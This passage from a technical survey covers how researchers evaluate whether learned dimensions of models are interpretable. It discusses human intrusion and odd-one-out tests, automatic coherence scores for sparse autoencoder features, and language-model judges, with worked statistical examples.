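| Rating | Examples from one dimension | How many dimensions raters call single concepts, and how often raters agree | Depends on how common each rating is |
| Odd-one-out | Three objects | How often a model's choice matches a person's | 1/3 |

### The intrusion test

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised the intrusion test for topic models. Such a model summarises a collection of documents as a set of topics, each of which assigns a probability to every word. The evaluator builds a question in three steps:

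1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The second condition keeps judges from rejecting the intruder merely because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask which one does not belong.

Most people asked to find the intruder among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow" pick "apple", but they have to guess when the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire". The score, called model precision, is the share of judges who pick the intruder.

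Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. Eight paid online workers answered each question. At the time, researchers usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents outside its training data. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, had the highest held-out likelihood in three of the six settings, but its topics got the worst results from the workers. Across the models, precision tended to fall as likelihood rose.

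The test may have disadvantaged the correlated topic model. As Chang and colleagues point out, the intruder for one topic can come from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot. An evaluator can check for this by recording which dimension each intruder came from and how strongly that dimension correlates with the tested one.

The judges' wrong answers can show why a topic scored low. One low-scoring topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words, and seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" instead of the intruder. The topic had a clear political theme and one stray word. Precision is also low when a topic has no theme at all, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two problems.

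### How many judges and dimensions

Suppose eight judges see the six items for one dimension, and six of them pick the intruder. The precision p is 0.75, and chance is 1/6, or about 0.17. With n judges and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the textbook formula, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range from 0.41 to 0.93. The judges clearly did better than chance, but eight judges are too few to tell an excellent dimension from a mediocre one. If all eight were guessing, four or more would pick the intruder about 3% of the time, so four correct answers is a reasonable minimum for a single dimension, although about 30 out of 1,000 meaningless dimensions would also reach it.

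When comparing whole models, adding dimensions helps more than adding judges. Suppose the average precision over 100 dimensions, with eight judges each, is 0.75. Treating the 800 answers as independent gives a margin of ±0.03, which is too narrow because people who see the same six items tend to make the same choice. A better method is to compute one precision per dimension and use the spread of those 100 values. If their standard deviation is 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√100 = 0.03, and the interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.81. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many dimensions.

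*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticises the intrusion test for its cost and for giving only a yes/no verdict on each dimension. Using several judges per dimension gives a graded score but costs more. Chang and colleagues paid $0.07 to $0.15 for ten answers, so 800 answers would cost $6 to $12 at those rates. Testing all 34 million features of the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained would cost at least $1.9 million, so evaluators have to test a random sample.

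### Testing the dimensions of word vectors

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used the intrusion test on word vectors in 2012, and many researchers later did the same. In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues used it to evaluate an early sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,000 dimensions, trained on 300-dimensional word vectors. Each question showed a dimension's top four words and an intruder, which was a word from the dimension's bottom half that ranked in the top 10% of another dimension. Three online workers answered each question. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one of the three answers at random if all the workers disagreed.

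The test started from two widely used sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, and covered 300 dimensions of each kind of vector. "Sparse coding" is an older method for making word vectors sparse.

| Vectors | Intruder found | All three judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 22.97% | 22% |
| GloVe, sparse coding | 28.18% | 21% |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68.35% | 47% |
| word2vec, original | 26.08% | 18% |
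| word2vec, sparse coding | 41.75% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE | 74.83% | 48% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 4% |

With 300 dimensions, each detection rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the rate for the original GloVe dimensions is indistinguishable from random guessing. SPINE's advantage over the original vectors is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead over sparse coding is harder to interpret, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE with an automatic coherence score known to correlate with human judgements but ran sparse coding with its recommended settings.

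Judges of the original GloVe dimensions all chose the same word five times as often as they would have by guessing, but they found the intruder hardly more often than chance. People share associations, so they can pick the same odd word even from a set of unrelated words. Agreement between judges is therefore evidence that a dimension has a meaning only if they also find the intruder.

Other studies have changed the procedure in ways that affect what the score covers:

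- *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) tests the 25 dimensions whose values vary most, so its results do not describe a typical dimension.
- Dimensions with negative values have two ends. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), usually only one end was interpretable, so an evaluator should score each end separately.
- *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) lets judges mark each word as "+", "±" or "−". They can then express doubt, or indicate that all or none of the words fit together, and do not have to guess.

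### Grouping and naming images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied the intrusion test to images. Its method cuts photographs of one class into segments, groups segments that lie close together in a network's internal space, and drops the outliers from each group. Thirty participants looked for the intruder among six images. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions about discovered concepts and 15 about hand-labelled ones.

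Participants found 99% of the intruders among the discovered concepts and 97% among the hand-labelled ones. The discovered concepts clearly look coherent, but the test was too easy to show which set was better, since both scores were close to the maximum. A harder test, with intruders drawn from similar-looking concepts, could better reveal a difference.

Participants in a second experiment saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept as the more meaningful group 95.6% of the time, against 50% by chance, and then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can agree that images belong together but disagree about what they show, which matters if the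 evaluator plans to display a name to users.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* describes a user study with three tasks. It compares the paper's Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), which discovers concepts without concept labels, with an earlier model of this kind, BotCL. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half of them about each model:

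- **Intrusion.** Find the intruder among five images.
- **Completion.** Look at four images of a concept and choose another image that belongs with them. The wrong options come from the same model's other concepts.
- **Naming.** Name the concept in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

In the first two tasks, participants could also answer "none", which counted as wrong. Participants were more accurate with LCBM's concepts, by up to 25 percentage points for intrusion and up to 64 for completion, though the typical advantage was probably smaller. The gap may have been larger for completion because that task also requires a model's concepts to differ from one another. If two concepts both show small brown animals, participants can spot an intruder in either set but may be unable to tell which set a new image belongs to.

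To score how similar the names were, the researchers compared their vectors from a sentence encoder (all-MiniLM-L6-v2), a network that gives phrases with similar meanings nearby vectors. Names for LCBM's concepts were more similar, by up to 0.35. One way to compute such a score is to average the cosine similarity over all pairs of participants. If three people write "dog", "puppy" and "animal", with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.6.

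This score gives credit for near-synonyms, but it is misleading when participants answer "no pattern". If they all do, the similarity is a perfect 1, although nobody could name the concept. An evaluator should report the share of "no pattern" answers and compute the similarity from the rest.

The study also covered few concepts per participant. An even split would mean three questions for each task and model. If everyone saw the same three, the results would be precise for those concepts but would reveal little about the others.

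### Which of three objects is the odd one out?

Evaluators can also check whether a model's dimensions resemble the ones people use to organise objects. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least similar to the other two. Each object provides context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which pair up as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

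Hebart, Zheng and colleagues derived dimensions from such choices in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (2020). There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of their 1,854 objects. They sampled only 0.14% of these, collecting 1.46 million responses from around 5,000 online participants, according to the commentary *How the mind sees the world*. A sample this small can be enough if a fairly small number of properties explains most choices.

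The method gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the predicted probability that a person pairs objects i and j when k is the third is

exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) / (exp(yᵢ · yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ · yₖ) + exp(yⱼ · yₖ))

A fitting procedure adjusts the numbers to match people's choices while keeping most of them near zero. Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, with tomato at (2, 0), milk at (1, 1), table at (0, 0) and wine at (0, 3). The predicted probability that a person pairs tomato with milk is 0.79 when the third object is table and 0.26 when it is wine.

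*Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior* (Hebart, 2025) describes the resulting 49 dimensions as largely sufficient to explain the similarity judgements. Later studies found 66 or 68 dimensions using a larger set of 4.7 million judgements, which came from 12,340 participants according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The number of dimensions depends on the amount of data and the fitting method, so it is not a count of human concepts.

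Even these dimensions do not always have one meaning. The 66 labels listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "animal-related" and "red", but also "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated". Wooden things are often brown, so people's choices among ordinary objects may not reveal which property they used. A model's dimension with an equally mixed label may be just as coherent as a human one.

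The instructions people receive also matter. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes three versions of the task, in which people compare objects by their appearance, their function or the settings where they occur. An evaluator should choose the version that matches the kind of concept being studied.

### Comparing networks with people

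A network can do the same task. The evaluator computes the dot product of each pair of image vectors, takes the pair with the highest value as the most similar, and counts the third image as the odd one out. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* defines the network's odd-one-out accuracy as the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human one. Chance is 33.3%, and a network cannot be expected to reach 100% because people disagree with one another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses the agreement between people to estimate the highest achievable accuracy, or ceiling, at 67.67%. An accuracy of 50% is therefore about halfway from chance to the ceiling.

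In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) derived dimensions from both people and a network to find out where the two differ. They derived 68 dimensions from the 4.7 million human judgements and 70 from 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an image classifier, on 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

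Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions. Two experts then rated both the network's dimensions and those that came from people, without knowing which were which. The experts judged whether each dimension reflected one concept, several or none they could interpret, and agreed 90.00% of the time. They also judged whether it was mainly visual, mainly about meaning, mixed or unclear, and agreed 81.86% of the time. A third rater settled disagreements. The network's dimensions were less interpretable overall and more often visual than the human ones, which were mostly about meaning.

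Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the ratings are, because raters agree on some dimensions by chance. Suppose two raters each put 85% of dimensions under "one concept", 10% under "several" and 5% under "not interpretable". By chance, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 73.5% of dimensions. If they actually agreed on 90%, Cohen's kappa, which is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), would be 0.62.

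Similarities between objects computed from the human dimensions had a correlation of 0.55 with those computed from the network dimensions. For a few dimensions, the closest match reached 0.80, but the rest matched less well. Even dimensions that matched well differed on some images. Mahner and colleagues found that the network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh. Heatmaps, generated images and edited photographs had all seemed to support the labels that people gave the network's dimensions. The researchers found the mismatch only when they looked for images on which the human and network dimensions disagreed.

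Du and colleagues ran a similar comparison with language models in 2025. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they derived three sets of 66 dimensions, one each from the choices of people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret and strongly aligned with the human ones and with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places. Both models are now several generations old. Even when overall alignment is strong, individual dimensions can still differ from human ones, as VGG-16's "animal" dimension did, and only comparing individual dimensions can reveal this.

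These derived dimensions summarise how a network arranges objects and are not units inside it. To evaluate an SAE feature or a concept bottleneck unit, researchers can run the 1,854 object images through the model and correlate the unit's activations with each human dimension. A unit with low correlations may still be meaningful, since it could represent something that rarely affects how people compare objects.

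### What judges can miss

Most of these tests show judges only the examples that activate a dimension most strongly, which may not be typical of everything that activates it. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, one LCBM concept stands for the digit 9, but the images that activate it most all contain two nines. A judge who saw only those might reasonably name it "double nine". Another LCBM concept is activated most by images of trucks, but it also activated on a photograph of a turtle.

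Sampling more widely reduces the problem. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) describes an intrusion test that draws the four matching words from a dimension's top 10%, which is 1,500 words for a vocabulary of 15,000. Mahner and colleagues showed labellers five rows of images, with the strongest in the first row and images from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles in the others. For an SAE feature, an evaluator can run a separate intrusion test for each activation range and see where precision falls to chance.

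Judges can pick the right intruder for the wrong reason. In a sample question from the LCBM study, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a correct answer does not show which difference the judge noticed or which one the model responds to. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for recognising basketball photographs was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training photographs they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. If judges saw whole photographs from such a concept, they would probably name it "basketball" and find every intruder. Showing judges only the relevant segment of each photograph helps, as do the masking and background tests described earlier.

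Once a dimension has a name, the evaluator can test the name directly. *Word Equations* (2020) gave some judges the dimension's label as a hint, which improved intruder detection (p = 0.040). A useful control would be a third group given a label from another dimension. If the wrong label helped as much as the right one, the improvement would not be evidence that the name fits the dimension.

**Experts and lay judges may see different things.** Someone without medical training might find no pattern in four drug names that a pharmacist would group at once. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their documents because success in early experiments required too much encyclopedic knowledge. This made the test fairer to the judges but excluded topics built around people and places. Evaluators should recruit judges who resemble the intended users and report results separately by expertise,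 though this is not always practical. Researchers evaluating the biomedical word vectors found recruiting enough qualified judges so hard and time-consuming that they gave up on the intrusion test and compared each dimension with a list of word categories instead.

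## Scoring the coherence of dimensions automatically

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, far more than people can judge, so evaluators use automatic scores that don't need concept labels. Some measure how similar a feature's strongest inputs are to one another. Others measure how well a language model can tell which inputs activate the feature.

### Averaging the similarity of strong inputs

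The similarity scores follow a common recipe:

1. Record how strongly each input in a large collection activates the feature.
2. Run the inputs through a separate encoder to get a vector for each.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors.
4. Average the similarities, with more weight on pairs in which both inputs activate the feature strongly.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1.0 on a photograph of a gull, 0.8 on a tern, 0.2 on a white van and zero on everything else. The weight of a pair is the product of its two activations.

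| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Similarity × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and tern | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Gull and van | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Tern and van | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Total | | 1.16 | 0.772 |

The score is 0.772 / 1.16 = 0.67. A plain average of the three similarities would be 0.40, because the van would count as much as the birds.

### The monosemanticity score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, apply this recipe to images. They rescale each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1 and use DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. With aₙ for the rescaled activation on image n and sₙₘ for the similarity of images n and m, the monosemanticity score is

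MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

where both sums cover all pairs of different images. Grandien and colleagues print a formula of this kind. The original paper instead divides by the number of pairs, but its published scores can't have come from that version. A feature active on 1% of images gives a non-zero weight to about one pair in 10,000, so it could score at most 0.0001, yet the published scores go up to 1.00.

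Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the image encoder CLIP. In CLIP's last layer, the original neurons had an average score of 0.01, while the averages for SAE features ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Much of this gap may arise because the original neurons are never fully off, which gives weight to unrelated images. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on ten pictures of parrots and 0.5 on 990 unrelated images. Pairs of parrot pictures then make up less than 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is close to the average similarity across all pairs of images, however similar the parrot pictures are to one another. The published scores fit this explanation, since the standard deviation among the original neurons is only 0.0002.

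The score also favours very sparse SAEs. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE reproduced 31% of the variance in CLIP's activations. With 50 active features, the average score fell to 0.07 and the SAE reproduced 75% of the variance. Evaluators should therefore compare SAEs at similar reconstruction quality.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed online workers the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two features or neurons. The workers chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study covered 1,000 pairs and 71 workers, and three workers judged each pair. The majority chose the higher-scoring set for 79.0% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

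| Difference in score | Pairs | Majority agrees with score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 63 | 100% |

(For the last row, the main text of the paper gives 93.5%.)

The score reliably separates a clear theme from a jumble, but a difference below 0.1 is a weak predictor of which of two features people will prefer. In addition, the workers judged similarity, which is what the score computes, so their answers do not show whether they could name the concept or recognise it in a new image.

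### The C² score

The C² (concept consistency) score compares the parts of images that activate a feature, because two photographs can both show a helmet and otherwise look quite different. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) introduced the score along with an image classifier that bases its decisions on SAE features and can trace each activation back to individual pixels.

1. Take the top 5% of the images that activate the feature, or at least ten. If fewer than ten images activate it, use them all, and leave out features with fewer than five.
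2. Use DINOv2 and an upsampling network to get a vector for every pixel, and subtract the average vector of the whole dataset.
3. For each image, average the pixel vectors, weighted by how much each pixel contributes to the feature's activation.
4. Divide the activations by their sum, so that they add up to 1. For every ordered pair of different images, multiply the two shares by the cosine similarity, and add up the results.
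5. Subtract the result for a "random concept", which highlights a random region in every image.

If we ignore the five-image minimum, the activations in the earlier example become shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With the same similarities, step 4 gives 2 · (0.20 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.1 + 0.04 · 0.2) = 0.39. This is lower than 0.67 because the formula leaves out each image's pairing with itself but doesn't rescale the remaining weights, which add up to only 0.58. For n equally active images, the highest possible value is 1 − 1/n, or 0.80 for five images and 0.90 for ten, so the formula slightly penalises rare features.

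The random baseline matters when a method finds separate concepts for each class. Images of one class resemble each other, so even random regions had a consistency of 0.40 within a class, compared with 0.0005 across all of ImageNet. Subtracting the baseline corrects for this only partly, because it limits class-specific concepts to a score of 0.60, while shared ones can score almost 1. For example, a class-specific concept with a consistency of 0.70 gets a C² score of 0.30, while a shared concept with a consistency of 0.50 gets 0.50. Dividing each score by its highest possible value, as in the chance correction for the concept alignment score, gives 0.50 for both. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found their shared concepts more consistent than those of earlier methods, but the subtraction may account for part of the lead over methods that look for concepts class by class.

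The researchers compared C² scores with human ratings from a study in which 38 volunteers saw the ten strongest images for each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. For each volunteer, they correlated the ranking of concepts from a late layer with the ranking by C² score. All 38 correlations were positive, 33 were above 0.4, and 20 were above 0.7.

The consistent direction is encouraging, but the volunteers were split into ten groups that saw different samples, so each correlation uses only a small part of the 100 late-layer concepts. The study's main purpose was to compare the new concepts with a baseline, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a study designed to evaluate the score could reveal more. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of ratings by having five online workers judge the consistency of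 each of about 1,000 features. Correlating those ratings with C² feature by feature would be a much stronger test.

### ConceptSim for text

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) uses a simpler version for sentences. For each concept, it clusters the activations to separate "active" sentences from the rest. ConceptSim is the plain average cosine similarity between the Sentence-BERT vectors of the active sentences.

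Because ConceptSim has no weights, its score depends heavily on which items the clustering counts as active. In the earlier example, the score would be 0.90 if only the gull and the tern counted as active, and 0.40 if the van did too.

| Score | Inputs that count | What the encoder compares | Weighted by activation | Baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score | All images | Whole images | Yes | None |
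| C² score | Top 5% of activating images | The responsible regions | Yes | Random regions |
| ConceptSim | Sentences in the active cluster | Whole sentences | No | None |

The evidence that ConceptSim agrees with people is indirect. Le Bail and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which cosine similarity correlated strongly with human annotations, but that study did not use their clustering step. The missing baseline is also a problem in text classification. A feature that responds to every sports story will score well on a news dataset, even if it represents nothing more specific than the class. An evaluator can check for this by subtracting the average similarity between random sentences of the same class from the feature's score.

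### The encoder decides what counts as similar

Some encoders give high similarities to almost any two images because their vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between images in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. For every network they evaluated, the monosemanticity score was highest when computed with CLIP and lowest when computed with DINOv3.

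Results from Pach and colleagues show how large the effect is and how to remove most of it. The table gives average scores in CLIP's last layer for the original neurons and for one SAE. The last row rescales the SAE's score using the neurons' score as the baseline: (SAE score − neuron score) / (1 − neuron score).

| | DINOv2 as encoder | CLIP as encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
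| SAE features | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| SAE features, rescaled | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The choice of encoder had little effect on how often the score agreed with the online workers, so either encoder can be used to rank features. But readers can't interpret a score of 0.6 without knowing which encoder produced it and what score two random images would get.

Rescaling cannot change what an encoder treats as similar. If an encoder groups images mainly by object, a feature for "red" will get a low score, because red cars, apples and dresses are far apart in its space. Conversely, CLIP can give a high score to a mixed feature, such as the earlier one that combined swimming pools and billiards.

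Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't use a separate encoder. They describe each image by the SAE features active on it, counting a feature as active when its activation exceeds its average in training. For any two images that activate the feature under test, they calculate the overlap by dividing the number of active features the images share by the number active on at least one of them. If one image activates "wings", "beak" and "sky" and the other "wings", "beak" and "sea", the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) is the average overlap over up to 1,000 pairs.

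TMS was less sensitive to the type of network than the monosemanticity score was. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, where inflated similarities are the smallest problem, the two scores had a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. But TMS measures similarity using the SAE instead of the encoder. A "red" feature still gets a low score if red things appear in many settings, and an SAE with several copies of each feature scores higher because the copies are active together.

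### Why narrow features win

Narrow features get higher similarity scores than broad ones, even with a perfect encoder. A feature that responds only to two near-identical photographs of one koala would score about 1, while one that correctly responds to all animals would score much lower, since a koala and a trout have little in common. This may be why the highest monosemanticity score was 1.00 in every layer when Pach and colleagues made the SAE 64 times as wide as the layer.

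They also trained an SAE with nested groups of features on photographs of plants and animals. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first and most general group to 0.24 in the last. The hierarchy metrics of Grandien and colleagues rely on this tendency of general features to score lower. But a low score can mean that a feature is general or that it is incoherent, and an evaluator has to look at the images to tell which. Choosing an SAE by its average score will favour one that splits "animal" into hundreds of breeds. It is safer to compare features that activate on similar numbers of images.

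### Describing a feature and predicting its activations

A language model can recognise that a koala and a trout are both animals, so a coherence score based on a language model need not penalise general features. In automated interpretability, one model writes a description of a feature from examples that activate it. A second model, or the same model in a new conversation, reads the description and predicts how the feature will respond to other examples. If the predictions are accurate, the feature has a meaning that can be put into words.

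Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe three common ways to score the predictions:

- **Simulation.** The model predicts how strong the activation is on a particular word. This requires a capable model and a lot of computation.
- **Detection.** The model predicts whether any word in a passage activates the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The model sees a passage with a word highlighted and predicts whether that word activates the feature.

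SAEBench, the test suite of Karvonen and colleagues, uses a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of correct predictions on M held-out passages:

score = (1/M) Σ [prediction for passage m is correct]

Like concept accuracy, this score is inflated when most of the correct answers are "no". If 4 of 14 passages activate a feature, always predicting "no" scores 10/14 = 0.71, so a score of 0.84 is only 0.13 above that baseline.

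The other SAEBench metrics cover reconstruction, absorption, the removal of unwanted knowledge, and several kinds of probing and intervention, but none measures whether a feature makes sense to a reader. In 2026, Chanin ran six of these metrics five times each on the same SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The last column in the table below shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise, calculated as 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five runs.

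| SAEBench metric | What the evaluator tests | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Do descriptions predict activations? | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | Does a single feature predict a known attribute? | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | Can an edit change one fact about something and leave related facts alone? | 0.706 | 0.004 |
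| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Does switching off features remove a misleading cue? | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Does switching off features affect only the intended class? | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, automated interpretability is fairly stable, but the noise estimate covers only repeated evaluations of one SAE. Chanin also trained four similar variants of an SAE three times each. On most metrics, including automated interpretability, the differences between variants were not clearly larger than the variation between training runs and checkpoints. A researcher who trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest score may therefore be choosing based on chance variation between runs.

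Some newer benchmarks are tuned to match existing scores. *CE-Bench* (2025) adds two measures of how a feature responds to contrasting texts and applies a penalty based on sparsity. It sets the size of the penalty so that its results match those of existing methods as closely as possible. Agreement with SAEBench is therefore not independent evidence that the score measures interpretability, and any error in the older scores can carry over.

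### Intruder detection by machine

A description can score poorly even when the feature is coherent, either because the feature responds to something people recognise at once but find hard to put into words, or because the model summarised the examples badly. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by giving a language model the intrusion test, which was originally designed for human judges.

1. Divide the feature's activations into ten bands of equal size, from weakest to strongest, and pick a band.
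2. Take four passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from that band, and highlight the tokens that activate the feature.
3. Add a passage that activates other features but not this one, with a similar number of tokens highlighted at random.
4. Ask the model which of the five passages is the intruder.
5. Repeat, and average the accuracy over all ten bands. The chance level is 20%.

They tested 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model, and did the human version of the task themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the strongest bands. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

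| Judge | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.48 |

On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, so the best model came close to human agreement. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores have, because people and models did the same task on the same features. But the judges were the researchers themselves, who know far more about SAE features than most users would.

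The last row of the table gives the result of replacing the language model with an encoder. Paulo and Belrose measured whether a new activating passage was closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. A small encoder turned each whole passage into one vector, so the highlighted tokens had little influence. A feature for the word "not" might activate in passages about football, tax and cooking, which such an encoder would place far apart. ConceptSim also compares whole sentences, so it could miss such features.

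Human judges mostly did better than the models, which suggests that the models were not relying on patterns people can't see. Those models are now several generations old, and stronger ones may detect patterns people miss, so anyone who switches to a newer model should repeat the comparison with human judges.

Comparing bands also tests whether a feature keeps its meaning at different strengths. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, and the model had to find the one from a different band. If the feature only marked a concept as present or absent, the model would do no better than chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weakly activating passage among four very strongly activating ones 51% of the time, so strong and weak activations often differ in recognisable ways.

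### When automatic scores disagree

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applied three kinds of score to 12 ways of representing what DINOv2 has learned, including its original neurons. The first used a panel of three vision-language models to rank the methods by how coherent their top images looked. The second measured how similar the top images were in the network's own internal space. The third, SIM@1, assigned each unit a single concept and checked how well that concept predicted the unit's activations over the whole image collection. The table gives the ranks, out of 12, of five of the methods.

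| Method | Model judges | Similarity of top images | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| DUNE | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PCA | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Across all 12 methods, the rank correlation is 0.90 between the similarity score and SIM@1, 0.76 between the similarity score and the model judges, and 0.71 between the judges and SIM@1. The scores agree on which methods are poor, but Semi-NMF can rank first or seventh depending on the metric. Settling which score is right would require human ratings of the same units.

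### The precedent of topic models

Researchers who study topic models have had this problem for longer. After Chang and colleagues showed that likelihood was a poor guide to human judgement, the field turned to automatic coherence scores. A common one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is high when a topic's top words often occur near each other in a reference collection of texts. For two words a and b, it is

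NPMI = ln(p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))) / −ln p(a, b)

If each of two words appears in 10% of text windows and they appear together in 5%, their NPMI is ln 5 / −ln 0.05 = 0.54. Independent words would score 0.

These scores had matched human judgements on classical topic models, and researchers then used them to argue that neural topic models were better. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues checked this in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* They compared a classical model with two neural ones on two datasets, using intrusion tests and direct ratings of topics. The automatic scores indicated a best model where the human judgements did not.

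A score can correlate well with human judgments of individual topics and still rank models incorrectly. If it overrates every topic of one model by the same small amount, the correlation within each model doesn't change, but the comparison between models is wrong. The studies of the monosemanticity score, the C² score and machine intruder detection all test agreement on individual features, so they don't establish whether these scores rank models correctly. Anyone claiming that one SAE is more interpretable than another should have people judge a random sample of features from both.

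Later work on topic models used language models as judges. Stammbach and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, found that the language models' judgements correlated more strongly with human judgements than the older coherence scores did. The models were better at rating a set of words than at finding an intruder, so the task format also matters.

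### Cases the top examples leave out

Suppose a feature named "white wings" responds to every white-winged gull but to no other white-winged bird. Its top images are similar, a language model can describe them, and judges will find any intruder. If gulls make up 20% of white-winged birds, the feature misses the other 80%. Absorption produces this kind of gap, and a coherence score will not reveal it. Le Bail and colleagues make the same point about ConceptSim, which measures precision (whether active inputs share a concept) but not recall (whether inputs with the concept activate the feature).

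Detection tests include passages or images that do not activate the feature, but a random sample rarely contains the informative ones. If 1% of images show white wings and the feature fails to activate on 80% of those, a random sample of ten non-activating images has only about an 8% chance of including one with white wings.

The evaluator therefore has to look for missed cases. They can search a collection for inputs that match the feature's description and count how many activate the feature. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) point to another method, in which an automated agent generates or edits images to find a concept's boundary, for example by changing an object's colour but not its shape. They consider this too resource-intensive for a full SAE dictionary but practical for the few dozen features that a task needs, and they still recommend that a person check the resulting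 names.

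## Checking that the same concepts appear when training is repeated

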